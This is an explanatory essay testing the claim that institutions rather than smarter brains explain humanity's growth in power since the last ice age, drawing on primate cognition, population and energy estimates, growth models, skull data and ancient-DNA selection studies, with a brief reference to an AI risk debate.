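# Ten thousand years of growing human power with much the same brain: what institutions explain

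## What is the argument, and what would it have to show?

About 12,000 years ago, as the last ice age was ending, every human being lived by hunting, fishing and gathering wild food, often in bands of a few dozen people who all knew one another. Today almost everyone lives in a state, which may hold tens or hundreds of millions of people and can dam rivers, launch satellites and send an army to the other side of the world. Yet the people who run modern states seem to be born with much the same brains as those foragers. All farming and every state arose during the Holocene, the warm, stable period that began about 11,700 years ago.

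Many people draw a lesson from this contrast. If the brains stayed the same while the power grew, then intelligence cannot explain the growth, and the credit must go to what people built around their brains: states, markets, writing, religions. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an essay from a research group that studies the future of AI, makes the case with two imaginary people. Alice is a genius in the stone age, and Bob is an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. His advantage can't come from his own intelligence, since Alice has more of it. It comes from discoveries that people shared and saved up, and from better coordination: Alice might see an occasional meeting of several tribes, while Bob has banks and instant messages. (The essay uses the point to question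 whether an AI somewhat smarter than a person would thereby overpower humanity.)

Most readers will feel the pull of this. How far it goes depends on what the words mean, and several of them are slippery.

### The terms

Power here means the capacity to change the environment, or to prevail over other species or other people. We can measure it by energy, population, territory or force. It belongs mostly to groups. An American can have a drink delivered but can't build a dam or win a war alone, while the United States can do both, so what one American can buy is only rough evidence of the country's power.

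"Minds" can mean either inherited capacity or developed ability. Inherited capacity is the mental ability people would have on average if they grew up in the same conditions. Developed ability is the skill they actually have after upbringing, schooling and practice. The economic historian Douglass North (1993) made nearly the same distinction in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, where he said that genes supply the mind's initial architecture and experience then builds on it. The claim that human minds haven't changed since the ice age has to be about inherited capacity. Developed ability has obviously changed, since most adults today can read and nobody could then.

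North also gave the standard definition of institutions, as "the humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction". He included formal constraints such as laws and constitutions, informal ones such as norms and conventions, and the way people enforce both. He distinguished institutions, which are the rules of the game, from organisations such as firms, parties and universities, which are the players. Organisations form in response to the rules, so rules that reward piracy will produce pirates. The definition doesn't require institutions to benefit society as a whole, and he thought formal rules mostly serve whoever had the bargaining power to write them.

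In everyday use, "the state" and "the market" refer to both the rules and the players. A slightly wider definition suits the debate better. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles, with their enforcement, that shapes how people deal with one another. Even under this definition, a steam engine is not an institution, and writing is at most a technique that institutions use. The definition needs some limit, because if everything outside the brain counted as an institution, the claim that institutions caused the growth in human power would be true by definition and explain nothing.

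The last term is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and practices that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists norms and institutions among the products of cumulative culture, along with tools, language and physics. Institutions are therefore one part of it and knowing how to smelt iron is another, so crediting human power to accumulated knowledge is not the same as crediting it to institutions.

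### What humans do and chimpanzees mostly don't

Every institution depends on people's ability to act together on purpose and their ability to keep what earlier generations worked out. In *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello (2022) argues that humans differ most clearly from other apes in the first ability. He calls it shared intentionality, in which two people form a goal or attend to something together, and each knows that the other knows they are doing so.

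He reviews experiments that compare chimpanzees with children. In one, two chimpanzees were each eating raisins when bananas appeared some metres away. They had to work together to get the bananas, and going for them meant giving up the raisins. Usually one set off and the other followed. They succeeded less often when a barrier made it hard to see each other. They never signalled to each other before leaving the raisins, although a noise would have been enough. Children in the same position often did communicate. In another experiment, a pair worked together for food, and one partner's reward arrived halfway through. Chimpanzees almost always took the reward and left, while children waited and kept working until their partner had been rewarded too. In a third, both partners had to pick the same box out of several. Chimpanzee pairs eventually settled on a box, but took just as long with a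 new partner because they had only learned to choose that particular box. Children learned that they had to match their partner's choice, and got faster with each new partner.

Some researchers read the ape evidence differently. They have watched bonobos break off grooming to investigate a noise, then return to the same partner and roles, using gestures to restart, and have suggested that the animals were committed to each other. Tomasello answers that a liking for grooming would explain this just as well, and that a partner shows commitment only by giving something up to keep it. He is defending his own hypothesis, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet run ape versions of some of the tests used on children.

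The cultural ratchet is the process by which a group keeps and builds on what earlier generations worked out. Somebody invents a crude version of a tool or practice, others learn it, somebody later improves it, others learn the improved version, and the group rarely loses the improvement. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, break this into four conditions: a new behaviour, its spread by social learning, a gain in performance, and the repetition of these steps to produce further gains. They then knew of only two animal studies that met all four, both of birds. In one, a homing pigeon that knew a route flew it with a novice, and the experimenters repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a new novice. After five such "generations", the routes were shorter than those of birds that had flown without any change of partner.

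So a simple ratchet is not beyond animals, and recent work on chimpanzees has narrowed the gap with humans further. van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave 66 sanctuary chimpanzees in Zambia a box that released food if an animal fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open, put the ball in and pushed the drawer shut. None managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups, and 14 others picked up the skill, each after watching a successful operation at least nine times. The chimpanzees could learn from others what they had failed to invent, but the experiment did not test whether they would go on to improve on it. *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024) reports a few instances of cumulative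 culture in the wild, helped by links between groups. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, with seemingly no fixed limit on what it can come to include, rather than because it accumulates or is copied faithfully.

One often-cited result suggests that the human cognitive advantage is fairly specific. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes tests in which Herrmann and colleagues compared two-and-a-half-year-old children with chimpanzees whose average age was ten. The two groups did about equally well on problems about the physical world, but the children did far better on social ones. This is evidence against the idea that humans are cleverer across the board from the start. It is weaker evidence about adults, because a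 toddler's physical reasoning still has a lot of developing to do.

Shared intentionality can't by itself explain the growth of the last ten thousand years, because the foragers at the beginning presumably had it already. Boyd and Richerson, in a passage that Mesoudi and Thornton quote, observe that the same brain lets the !Kung live in the Kalahari, the Inuit in the Arctic and the Ache in the forests of Paraguay, each with skills that no one person could have invented. But humans can do this so much better than chimpanzees at least partly because they inherit different minds, which is a difficulty for the argument about institutions. The slogan that institutions rather than intelligence make a species dominant conflates comparing humans with other animals and comparing modern humans with ancient ones. The Holocene provides evidence only about the second comparison, which is also the only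 one where the minds are roughly alike.

Shared intentionality also doesn't obviously explain how people went from cooperating in bands to cooperating in states. North pointed out that cooperation is fairly easy when people are few, deal with each other repeatedly, and know how the others have behaved before, but hard to sustain among large numbers of strangers who may never meet again. Institutions are supposed to sustain it by making it in people's interest to keep bargains with those they don't know.

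### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises, it runs like this:

1. Since the last ice age, human power has grown by orders of magnitude.
2. Over the same period, the minds of individual people did not change to match.
3. So something other than a change in individual minds caused the growth.
4. That something was institutions.

The growth in human power can be measured, and hardly anyone disputes it. It is harder to show that minds stayed much the same. That claim is about inherited capacity, for which ancient DNA now supplies some evidence, and it requires only that any change was too small to account for the growth in power. But the argument assumes that small changes in minds have small effects. The comparison with chimpanzees gives reason to doubt this, because a difference that first appears when human toddlers point at things leads, many steps later, to cities.

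It also doesn't strictly follow that the growth came from "something other than minds". Inherited capacity could have stayed flat while schooling and practice greatly raised developed ability. The cause of the growth would then lie outside the genes, but part of it would still have worked by making people more able.

The last premise is the weakest because so far it rests on ruling out other explanations, and several remain. A better climate, domesticated crops, larger populations, fossil fuel and accumulated knowledge could all have raised human power. AI Impacts puts shared knowledge first and coordination second. North gives institutions stronger support, calling them "the underlying determinant of economic performance". But even he wrote that a complete theory would have to combine institutions with technology and population, and that economists had not yet done this. He also held that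 most societies in history got stuck with institutions that never came to support trade among strangers. If so, having institutions is not enough to explain the growth in human power, and the premise has to specify which ones raised it.

### Three conclusions that need different premises

People draw at least three conclusions from these steps, often in one breath.

The most modest conclusion is that power can grow without smarter individuals. The first two premises are enough to support this, whether the growth came from institutions, coal or the weather. Specialisation is a plausible mechanism. Vinicius, Rizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour*, built simulations in which specialists split the mental burden of a growing culture between them, so that the group comes to know more than any member has to learn. A simulation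 shows only that this could happen, but that is enough for this conclusion. If "smarter" refers to developed ability, though, the conclusion needs more support, because developed ability did change.

A bolder conclusion is that intelligence did not limit the growth of power, so power would have grown no faster if people had been born with greater capacity. The four premises don't establish this, even if all of them are true. A savings account that pays 5 per cent a year grows about a thousandfold in 142 years, though the interest rate never changes. The rate still matters, because at 6 per cent the balance would have grown nearly four thousandfold. Inherited capacity may be like the interest rate. If the stock of knowledge and institutions grows at a rate r, and r depends on how capable people are, then over t years the stock multiplies by e^(rt) while inherited capacity stays the same.

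The better the evidence that minds held constant, the less we can learn from the Holocene about what different minds would have done, because it contains no case of them. AI Impacts grants that much of Bob's power probably did come from applying intelligence, namely Alice's and that of everyone between them, and leaves open whether innovation, and so intelligence, ultimately explains all of it. The modest conclusion can stand without settling that question, but the bolder one depends on the answer. It needs a further premise, that people built up knowledge and institutions at a pace that hardly depended on how well they could think. Some evidence supports this premise, since people who copy whoever is most successful can keep and refine a technique without understanding why it works. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which reviews these findings, adds that they do not rule out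 a role for causal reasoning, and treats it as an open question how much cumulative culture depends on it.

The boldest conclusion is that more intelligence would add little in the future. This assumes that extra intelligence brings little benefit from where humanity now stands, and that this would remain true beyond the range of any human mind. AI Impacts offers two observations in its favour. Geniuses today live much like everybody else, and the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, by reputation one of the cleverest scientists who ever lived, working on it. The first observation seems weak, because most of the benefit of a discovery goes to other people, so the inventor's standard of living is a poor measure of what the invention was worth. The Manhattan Project is a better example, but it shows what one exceptional person adds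 to a large effort, not what would happen if all hundred thousand were exceptional. AI Impacts itself acknowledges that some fields may depend heavily on their few most capable people.

Either of the two bolder conclusions could also be true without the other. Limited intelligence could have held humanity back for ten thousand years, and more of it could still add little now if most of what intelligence can achieve has already been achieved. Or more intelligence could have made little difference to foragers, who had few materials and no books to apply it to, but make a large difference to people with laboratories and libraries.

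## How much has human power grown since the last ice age?

The argument about institutions starts from the claim that human power has grown by orders of magnitude. Nearly every measure shows growth, but the increases range from about fourfold to many thousandfold, and the early figures are mostly informed guesses.

### People and energy

HYDE, a database of past population and land use, is the usual source for population over this span. Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*, estimate that the world held 4.4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 7.257 billion in 2015. The population grew about 1,650-fold, from one person per 30 square kilometres of land to 56 people per square kilometre.

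Nobody counted the foragers of 10,000 BCE. For the years before 1950, the researchers took most of their figures from earlier compilations, including Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 population atlas. Their range for 10,000 BCE runs from under ten thousand people to 8.9 million. The low end is hard to believe, since people had already settled every continent except Antarctica. The high end would reduce the estimated growth to about 800-fold. A newer version of the database runs to 2023, but it has no publication of its own yet, according to pastclim's *HYDE_3.3_baseline*, the manual for software that supplies the data.

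Energy use per person is harder to reconstruct. In *Social Development* (2010), the historian Ian Morris tried to estimate it for the whole period, counting food, animal feed, fuel and raw materials. He puts foragers in 10,000 BCE at 5,000 kilocalories (the calories on food packets) per person per day, Roman Italy at 31,000 and Americans in 2000 at 230,000. Most of the increase went into fires, animals, buildings and machines. Little of it was food that people ate, because anyone who eats much less than 2,000 kilocalories a day for long will starve and anyone who eats much more than 3,000 will become ill.

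For 1800 and 1900, Morris combined population data with fuel figures, including those of the energy historian Vaclav Smil. For earlier periods, he relied more on archaeology and on comparison with better-documented peoples who lived in similar ways. He started from rough estimates that the geoscientist Earl Cook published in 1971 without giving sources, and he admits that the work "calls for constant guesswork".

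His figures also follow whichever region led the West at the time, which was the hills of southwest Asia in 10,000 BCE and the United States in 2000. Japan, the leading region of the East in 2000, used 104,000 kilocalories per person a day, and the world average was far lower. The world now uses roughly 600 exajoules of commercial energy a year, which is about 73 gigajoules for each of its 8.2 billion people, or 48,000 kilocalories a day. Adding food brings the total to about 50,000.

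Multiplying people by energy gives a rough measure of what humanity as a whole commands:

- 10,000 BCE: 4.4 million people × 5,000 kilocalories = 22 billion kilocalories a day
- Today: 8.2 billion people × 50,000 kilocalories = 410 trillion kilocalories a day

Humanity uses about 18,600 times as much power as it did in 10,000 BCE. The entire species then ran on about one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and today it runs on the equivalent of about 20,000 such reactors.

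Most of this growth comes from population, which doubled almost eleven times, while energy per person doubled a little over three times. With HYDE's high estimate for the early population, the ratio falls to about 9,200. If the average forager used only 4,000 kilocalories a day, which is near the bottom of Morris's range for simple tropical societies, it rises to about 23,000. It would be a mistake to use the American figure for everybody alive today, which would push the ratio above 85,000. A fair summary is that human power grew about ten or twenty thousand times, at an average rate of only about 0.08 per cent a year.

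### Land and other animals

Crops covered less than 1 per cent of the world's land outside Antarctica until about 1 CE. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues estimate that they covered 2.2 per cent in 1700 and 12.2 per cent in 2015. Grazing land grew from 5.1 to 24.9 per cent over the same period, although about two thirds of it is still natural range that herders have not converted to pasture. Cropland has grown only about fivefold since 1700, while population has grown about twelvefold.

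The early land figures add little independent evidence because, for years before 1960, the researchers multiplied their population estimates by an assumed amount of land per person. Any error in the population estimates therefore carries over into the land figures. The farmland figures also omit an older form of control over land, since foragers were burning vegetation to open it up for hunting long before anyone planted a crop.

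The growth of human power over other species can be seen in the total weight of animals. *Circling the drain*, a review of the extinction crisis, gives a total of about 300 million tons of vertebrates 11,000 years ago and 1,850 million tons in 2015. The modern figure leaves out birds, amphibians and seals, among others. Domesticated animals made up 76 per cent of the 2015 total, humans 23 per cent and wildlife 1 per cent. Four million foragers would have weighed less than a thousandth of the earlier total, so the human share has grown several hundredfold. Over the same period, wildlife lost more than nine tenths of its mass.

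Both the starting and current figures are rough. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the mass of large land mammals, including people and livestock, has risen about 4.5 times, from 0.04 to 0.17 billion tonnes of carbon. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes journalists and campaigners for repeating this comparison as though the starting value were reliable, when the scientists who produced it had warned that it was not. If ancient herds were larger than those scientists assumed, total mass has grown less and wild mammals have declined more than the estimate suggests. The baseline also predates the extinction of mammoths and many other large mammals. Much of that extinction happened before the Holocene began, so hunters or a changing climate may have caused some of the change that seems due to farmers and states.

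Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in 2023 that today's wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes, compared with about 390 million for humans and 630 million for livestock. Their livestock figure is less than half the one in *Circling the drain*. Luca Santini and colleagues proposed a different method, based on each species' population density in the places where it has been studied. In *Reply to Santini et al* (2024), Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues repeated that calculation for 158 species and got 55 million tonnes, about 85 per cent of it in just ten species. They concluded that the method implied implausibly large populations. Even 55 million tonnes is only about a seventh of what humans weigh, so the dispute hardly affects the comparison.

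*Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, compares how much people and animals move by multiplying mass by distance travelled. Its estimate for wild land animals could be off by a factor of about three, and its estimate for people and their vehicles by about 1.3.

### Morris's index

Morris wanted a single number for what he calls social development, a society's ability to get things done. He built it from four traits:

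- energy capture per person;
- organisation, for which he uses the population of the largest city;
- war-making capacity;
- information technology, which combines how many people could read, write and calculate with the means they had for storing and sending information.

Morris scored the leading region of the West and the leading region of the East at intervals from 14,000 BCE to 2000. The region that led on a trait in 2000 gets 250 points for it, and every other score is in proportion. Roman Italy, with 31,000 kilocalories per person compared with America's 230,000, gets about 34 points for energy. The city of Rome, with about a million inhabitants, gets 9 for organisation.

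| Date | Energy per person, West (kilocalories a day) | War-making, West (points) | Total, West | Total, East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 5,000 | 0 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| 5000 BCE | 8,000 | 0 | 8.8 | 7.1 |
| 1 CE | 31,000 | 0.12 | 43.3 | 34.2 |
| 700 | 25,000 | 0.04 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| 1700 | 32,000 | 0.35 | 41.0 | 45.3 |
| 1800 | 38,000 | 0.50 | 50.6 | 49.8 |
| 1900 | 92,000 | 5 | 170.2 | 71.1 |
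| 2000 | 230,000 | 250 | 906.4 | 564.8 |

The Western total on Morris's index was about 166 times as high in 2000 CE as in 10,000 BCE. Morris designed the index to find out when the West was ahead of the East, and he concedes that errors of 20 per cent would overturn his answer. Errors of that size would not matter here, because they are small compared with a 166-fold increase.

It is less clear what the total means. In *Developing Scales of Development*, a review of the book version, Currie (2014) points out that the four traits do not really carry equal weight. Energy generally supplies 75 per cent or more of the score, because foragers already captured some energy but had no cities, armies or writing to speak of. In 2000, however, energy supplies little more than a quarter of the Western total. About two thirds of the points the West gained in the twentieth century came from weapons and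 information. Energy capture per person rose only two and a half times in that century, while the index rose more than five times. So the index mostly measures energy use up to 1800, and its twentieth-century rise mostly reflects the decision to give missiles and computers 250 points each.

Morris replies that an index made of energy alone has much the same overall shape. Currie agrees that the broad pattern is probably right. He checked it against the sizes of the largest cities, which he considers the most objective part of the data, and found nearly the same history of East and West. He still worries that a single scale can't show whether societies reached the same score in different ways.

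A bigger gap in the index, as a measure of the species' power, is that it hardly counts people. It measures energy use per person, and population affects the score only through the size of the largest city and of armies. A world with ten times as many equally equipped villages would get the same score. Since population growth accounts for most of the 18,600-fold increase in total energy use, the index misses most of that increase.

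### Weapons, and power over other people

Morris's war-making scores rise about two thousandfold between the Rome of Augustus and the United States of 2000. Almost all of that increase comes from weapons, transport and supply, and very little from bigger armies. Rome had roughly 250,000 soldiers in the 30s BCE, and the largest army in 2000, China's, had about 2.25 million active troops. A British rifleman of 1900 normally fired 20 to 30 rounds a minute, while an M16 rifle can fire at least 700. The US Eighth Air Force dropped 700,000 tons of explosive on Germany in three years, and in 1961 the Soviet Union tested a single bomb equivalent to at least 50 million tons.

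Turning such facts into a score takes a lot of judgment. Morris calls his ratio of 50 to 1 between 2000 and 1900 a "guesstimate" and thinks 100 to 1 just as plausible. The American military historian Trevor Dupuy used a more mechanical method. He multiplied a weapon's rate of fire by the number of people each strike could hit, adjusted for range, accuracy and reliability, and assumed that the enemy stood packed together in the open. A sword scores about 20, a seventeenth-century musket slightly less, a machine gun of the First World War over 3,000, and a one-megaton nuclear bomb about 700 million. In practice, armies spread out as weapons improved, and Dupuy found that the share of soldiers killed or wounded in a day's battle had tended to fall.

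Power over other people is relative, so if two rivals both double their firepower, neither can coerce the other any more than before. Power over nature can grow for everybody at once, since everybody can have more food and fuel. More powerful weapons let people destroy more, but their ability to prevail depends on the gap between them and their opponents. On Morris's scores, the West's military advantage over the East went from 1.5 to 1 in 1 CE to 20 to 1 in 2000, though the East was ahead from about 500 to 1400.

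The number of people one group can rule has clearly grown. Turchin and Hoyer (2021), in *The horse bit and bridle kicked off ancient empires*, connect this to a wave of new military technology in the ancient world. Many societies perished in the deadlier wars that followed, but the Persian, Roman and Han Chinese empires each came to rule tens of millions of people, compared with a few dozen in a forager band.

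*Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) is a statistical study of military technology in ten regions over the ten thousand years before the Industrial Revolution. It found three strong predictors of change, which the publisher's press release (PLOS, *Rise of the War Machines*, 2021) lists as world population, connections between regions and major technological advances. These predictors are not necessarily causes. The size of a state and the sophistication of its government mattered little. This counts against the assumption that better-organised states produced better weapons, though a state that invents nothing can still make deadlier use of what it copies.

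### Steady acceleration or a few jumps?

On an ordinary graph, Morris's scores look flat until about 1800 and then rise sharply. On a logarithmic graph, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, they climb through most of the period, more and more steeply. Morris concludes that the last two centuries are an extreme case of growth that had lasted thousands of years. He rejects the economist Gregory Clark's claim that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person of 100,000 BCE, because Clark's comparison leaves out the slow accumulation of houses, tools and clothes.

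Energy per person in the West grew faster over time, but with long interruptions. At the average pace between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, it would have taken about 7,400 years to double. Over the next five thousand years, the doubling time was about 2,600 years. Growth then stopped, and energy per person fell from 31,000 kilocalories in 1 CE to 25,000 by 700 and had only reached 32,000 in 1700. Morris thinks that farming societies had reached a limit they could not pass until the British learned to turn the heat of burning coal into motion. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, the doubling time was under 80 years.

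In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) divided the history of total world output into three modes separated by distinct jumps, each mode with a roughly constant growth rate. In his account, output doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every thousand years under farming, and every fifteen years under industry.

David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a single accelerating curve instead. Under ordinary exponential growth, each doubling takes as long as the last. In Roodman's model the growth rate itself rises with the size of the economy. Leaving out the random shocks he added, the equation for output Y is

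dY/dt = aY^(1+b), with b greater than zero.

Each doubling then takes less time than the one before. If b is 1, each takes half as long, and since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to only 2, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. This is hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity on a definite date. Roodman's median estimate of that date was 2047. He took the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model must break down at some point. Population no longer grows this way. Its growth rate peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent.

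In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) doubted that the early data could support a smooth curve. Estimates of world output in ancient times are largely population estimates multiplied by an assumed income, and the population estimates are weak. Within HYDE's range, the population in 10,000 BCE could have been 8.9 million instead of 4.4 million, which would remove one of the roughly six doublings before 1 CE. Without the early points, the data mainly show the jump around the Industrial Revolution, which both a smooth acceleration and a sudden change of mode can fit.

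Garfinkel's doubts seem justified. The seventeen centuries without net growth in Western energy use per person fit separate jumps better than one accelerating process, although a smooth trend with large random shocks could also produce them. A single cause could drive an accelerating process throughout, but separate jumps would need causes that arrived, or became strong enough, at particular times.

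## Did human minds stay the same?

The argument about institutions also depends on people's inherited mental capacity having changed too little to account for this growth. Nobody can test this by raising a child from 10,000 BCE in a modern household, so the evidence has to come from human remains. For a long time researchers had only skulls to study, but since 2010 they have also had DNA.

### Skulls

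The inside of a skull preserves the size and outer shape of the brain it held. In *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (2018), the palaeoanthropologists Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz scanned 20 fossil skulls of *Homo sapiens* and made a virtual cast of the space inside each one. Brain size was already within today's range 300,000 years ago, at about 1,400 millilitres in the oldest fossils, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. But those early brains were elongated, and became round like ours as the parietal areas, towards the top and back of the head, and the cerebellum underneath bulged outwards. Only the fossils younger than 35,000 years have the fully round shape, according to the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently*, so it probably appeared between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

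The date is uncertain because there are few fossils. According to Archaeology's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018), four of the skulls are between 115,000 and 120,000 years old, and the next oldest is only about 36,000. Even the latest possible date is more than 20,000 years before the first farms. This fits the premise that the brain stayed much the same but doesn't prove it, since brains with the same outline can differ inside.

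Researchers dispute what happened to brain size afterwards. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) compiled 985 brain volumes covering ten million years of apes, human ancestors and modern humans, and looked for dates when the trend changed. They found that brain size grew faster from about 2.1 million years ago, grew more slowly from 1.5 million years ago, and fell sharply from only 3,000 years ago. The slope of their line implies a loss of about 11 per cent since then. They suggested that people in large societies could rely on specialists and stored knowledge, so a smaller brain, which takes less energy to run, sufficed. They compared humans with ants, which also divide labour and make decisions as groups.

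Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, reanalyzed the same skulls. Only 23 of them came from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, the period in which DeSilva and colleagues placed the fall. More than half, 578 skulls, were in a single category dated to the last hundred years, and 165 of those belonged to Australian hunter-gatherers, who had never lived in the kind of society thought to have shrunk brains. When Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the skulls within each century, to keep the recent ones from dominating the results, and looked at modern humans alone, the bend disappeared. They concluded that brain size had been "remarkably stable" for 300,000 years.

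DeSilva and others replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that averaging by century gives a single skull from one century the same weight as several hundred from another. They excluded a large nineteenth-century collection with a bad history, added other skulls, and compared the averages directly. The 136 modern human skulls from before the Holocene averaged 1,458 millilitres, against about 1,300 for recent people. An older worldwide survey of 5,288 skulls puts the recent average a little higher, at 1,349. DeSilva and others conceded that their original sample had such a high proportion of recent skulls that it might have made the decline look later than it was.

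The critics seem right that these skulls can't date a change to 3,000 years ago. But the fall in brain size looks real, because researchers using different collections have kept finding one for decades. Smaller bodies explain some of it, but only about 22 millilitres, the anthropologist John Hawks estimates.

Whether brains shrank or stayed the same size matters little to the argument about institutions, because neither would explain the growth in human power, and shrinking brains would make it even harder to explain. A smaller brain also isn't necessarily less able. Albert Einstein's was about 1,291 millilitres, slightly below the modern average.

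### Finding selection in ancient DNA

DNA allows a more direct test. If some genetic variants make people slightly better at mental tasks, a change in inherited capacity should appear as a change in how common those variants are. The largest study of this kind is *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026). It covers 15,836 people who lived in Europe and neighbouring parts of the Near East over the past 18,000 years, including 10,016 with new data, and 6,438 living people.

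Selection, in which carriers of a genetic variant leave more descendants, is hard to identify because variants also become more or less common for other reasons. Farmers moved into Europe from the Near East, herders later spread from the steppe, and each group brought its own mix of variants. In small populations, frequencies also drift by chance. Selection is usually not the biggest cause of change.

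To isolate it, Akbari and colleagues used how closely each person in the sample was related to every other. For each of 9.7 million variants they fitted the equation

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + st + g

Here p is the variant's frequency in the population where a person lived, α is a constant, and t is time in units of two generations, or 58 years. The term g is what that person's relatedness to everyone else would predict, so it accounts for migration and drift. The strength of selection is s. If the equation fits clearly better with a nonzero s, the variant rose or fell too steadily for ancestry and chance to explain.

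Even weak selection can make a variant much more common over thousands of years. Among the variants that passed the test, the median s was 0.86 per cent. At that rate, a variant would rise from a frequency of 5 per cent to about 19 per cent in ten thousand years.

They found 479 places in the genome where they put the probability of selection above 99 per cent. No earlier study had found more than 21. Many of the clearest cases involve disease or skin colour. Even so, steady selection in one direction accounts for only about 2 per cent of the change in the frequencies of gene variants.

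### The score for intelligence tests

No common variant has much effect on how well people do in intelligence tests, so Akbari and colleagues used polygenic scores, which combine many variants. To build a score, geneticists first estimate, from living people who have taken a test, how much better or worse the carriers of each variant do on average. They can then add up the estimates for the variants in any genome, including that of someone who died 8,000 years ago. The researchers used 563 sets of such estimates, for traits from body fat to schizophrenia, and tested whether each score had risen or fallen by more than relatedness would predict.

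The genetic score for intelligence-test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations in ten thousand years, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard deviation measures how widely the score varies among living people, so a rise of 0.74 would take somebody from about the 23rd percentile to the middle. The scores for years of schooling and household income also rose, by 0.63 and 1.12. A great many variants contributed to these rises, and the researchers had to remove between 449 and 1,056 places in the genome before the rises stopped being statistically significant. Most of the increase came before about 2,000 years ago, and the trend has since moved towards zero.

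A rise like this could be an illusion. Suppose that people in one part of Europe stay at school longer because the schools there are better. They also share a good deal of ancestry, so variants common among them will look as if they promote schooling. If that ancestry spread over the centuries, the score would rise without any change in ability. The problem can be serious. Akbari and colleagues found an overwhelming trend in the score for height when they ignored relatedness, but no significant trend when they corrected for it.

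The researchers worried that accidents of ancestry might have distorted the European estimates of each variant's effect, so they checked the schooling result, which rests on the largest studies, in other ways. One check replaced those estimates with ones from East Asians, which should not share the same distortions. The score still rose among ancient West Eurasians, and chance would produce such a result less than once in ten thousand attempts.

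Another check used family studies, which can separate a variant's direct effect on the child who carries it from its effect through the parents, who may also carry it and create a different home. The score for direct effects also rose, but the evidence was much weaker, with results that chance would produce two or three times in a hundred. Family studies are still small, so a real effect would be expected to produce a weak signal, though chance alone could occasionally produce one too.

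The traits that selection favoured are harder to identify. When the researchers split schooling into cognitive and non-cognitive parts, the scores for both showed selection, and they could not statistically distinguish the two trends. The score for brain volume showed no trend, even though brain volume and schooling have a modest genetic correlation of 0.26. So the DNA provides no evidence, at least in West Eurasia, that selection was making brains either smaller or bigger.

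Akbari and colleagues stress that nobody could have measured schooling or test results in societies without writing. Selection must therefore have acted on some other trait that the same variants affect. Those variants overlap heavily with the ones that lower body fat and other risk factors for type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on how bodies handle food. In Iceland over the past century, selection went the other way and lowered the genetic score for schooling.

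The Broad Institute's press release *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* states more bluntly that the results "do not mean that Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier". This is a fair warning, because the study doesn't establish whether they did.

### From a score to an ability

A change of 0.74 standard deviations in the score is not a change of 0.74 standard deviations in ability, because the score is a poor predictor of how anyone does. Suppose it correlates 0.25 with test results among people alive today. That number is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic concrete. A person one standard deviation higher on the score would then do, on average, a quarter of a standard deviation better on the test, and the rise over ten thousand years would imply

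0.74 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19 standard deviations,

or just under three IQ points. With a correlation of 0.15 the answer would be about 0.11, and with 0.35 about 0.26.

This covers only the part of inherited capacity that the score captures. A correlation of 0.25 means that the score accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in test results (0.25 squared), so it must miss many variants that matter. The total change could be several times larger than 0.19 if those variants moved in the same direction, or zero or even negative if they moved the other way. Part of the correlation may also come from the homes that parents with high scores create, in which case the figure overstates what the child inherits.

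Geneticists measured all these effects in industrial societies, among people who had been to school. A variant that helps a child sit still in a classroom may have made no difference to a forager, or may have been a disadvantage. The skeletons of early European farmers show signs of poor nutrition, and badly fed children may well have grown up less able than their grandparents even while the genetic score was rising. No single number can describe how much more or less able people became, because the answer depends on where and how one imagines raising them.

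### Why such scores cannot rank populations

A higher average on the same score in one living population than in another wouldn't show that the first has greater inherited capacity.

The estimates behind these scores come from people of European ancestry. Many of the variants in a score have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited with a nearby variant that does. These pairings differ between populations, so an estimate that works in Britain can be useless or misleading in Nigeria. Ancestry can also introduce small biases into the estimates, and because a score sums thousands of them, biases in the same direction accumulate. The false trend in height arose among the fairly closely related peoples of West Eurasia, and comparisons between continents are more prone to the same error.

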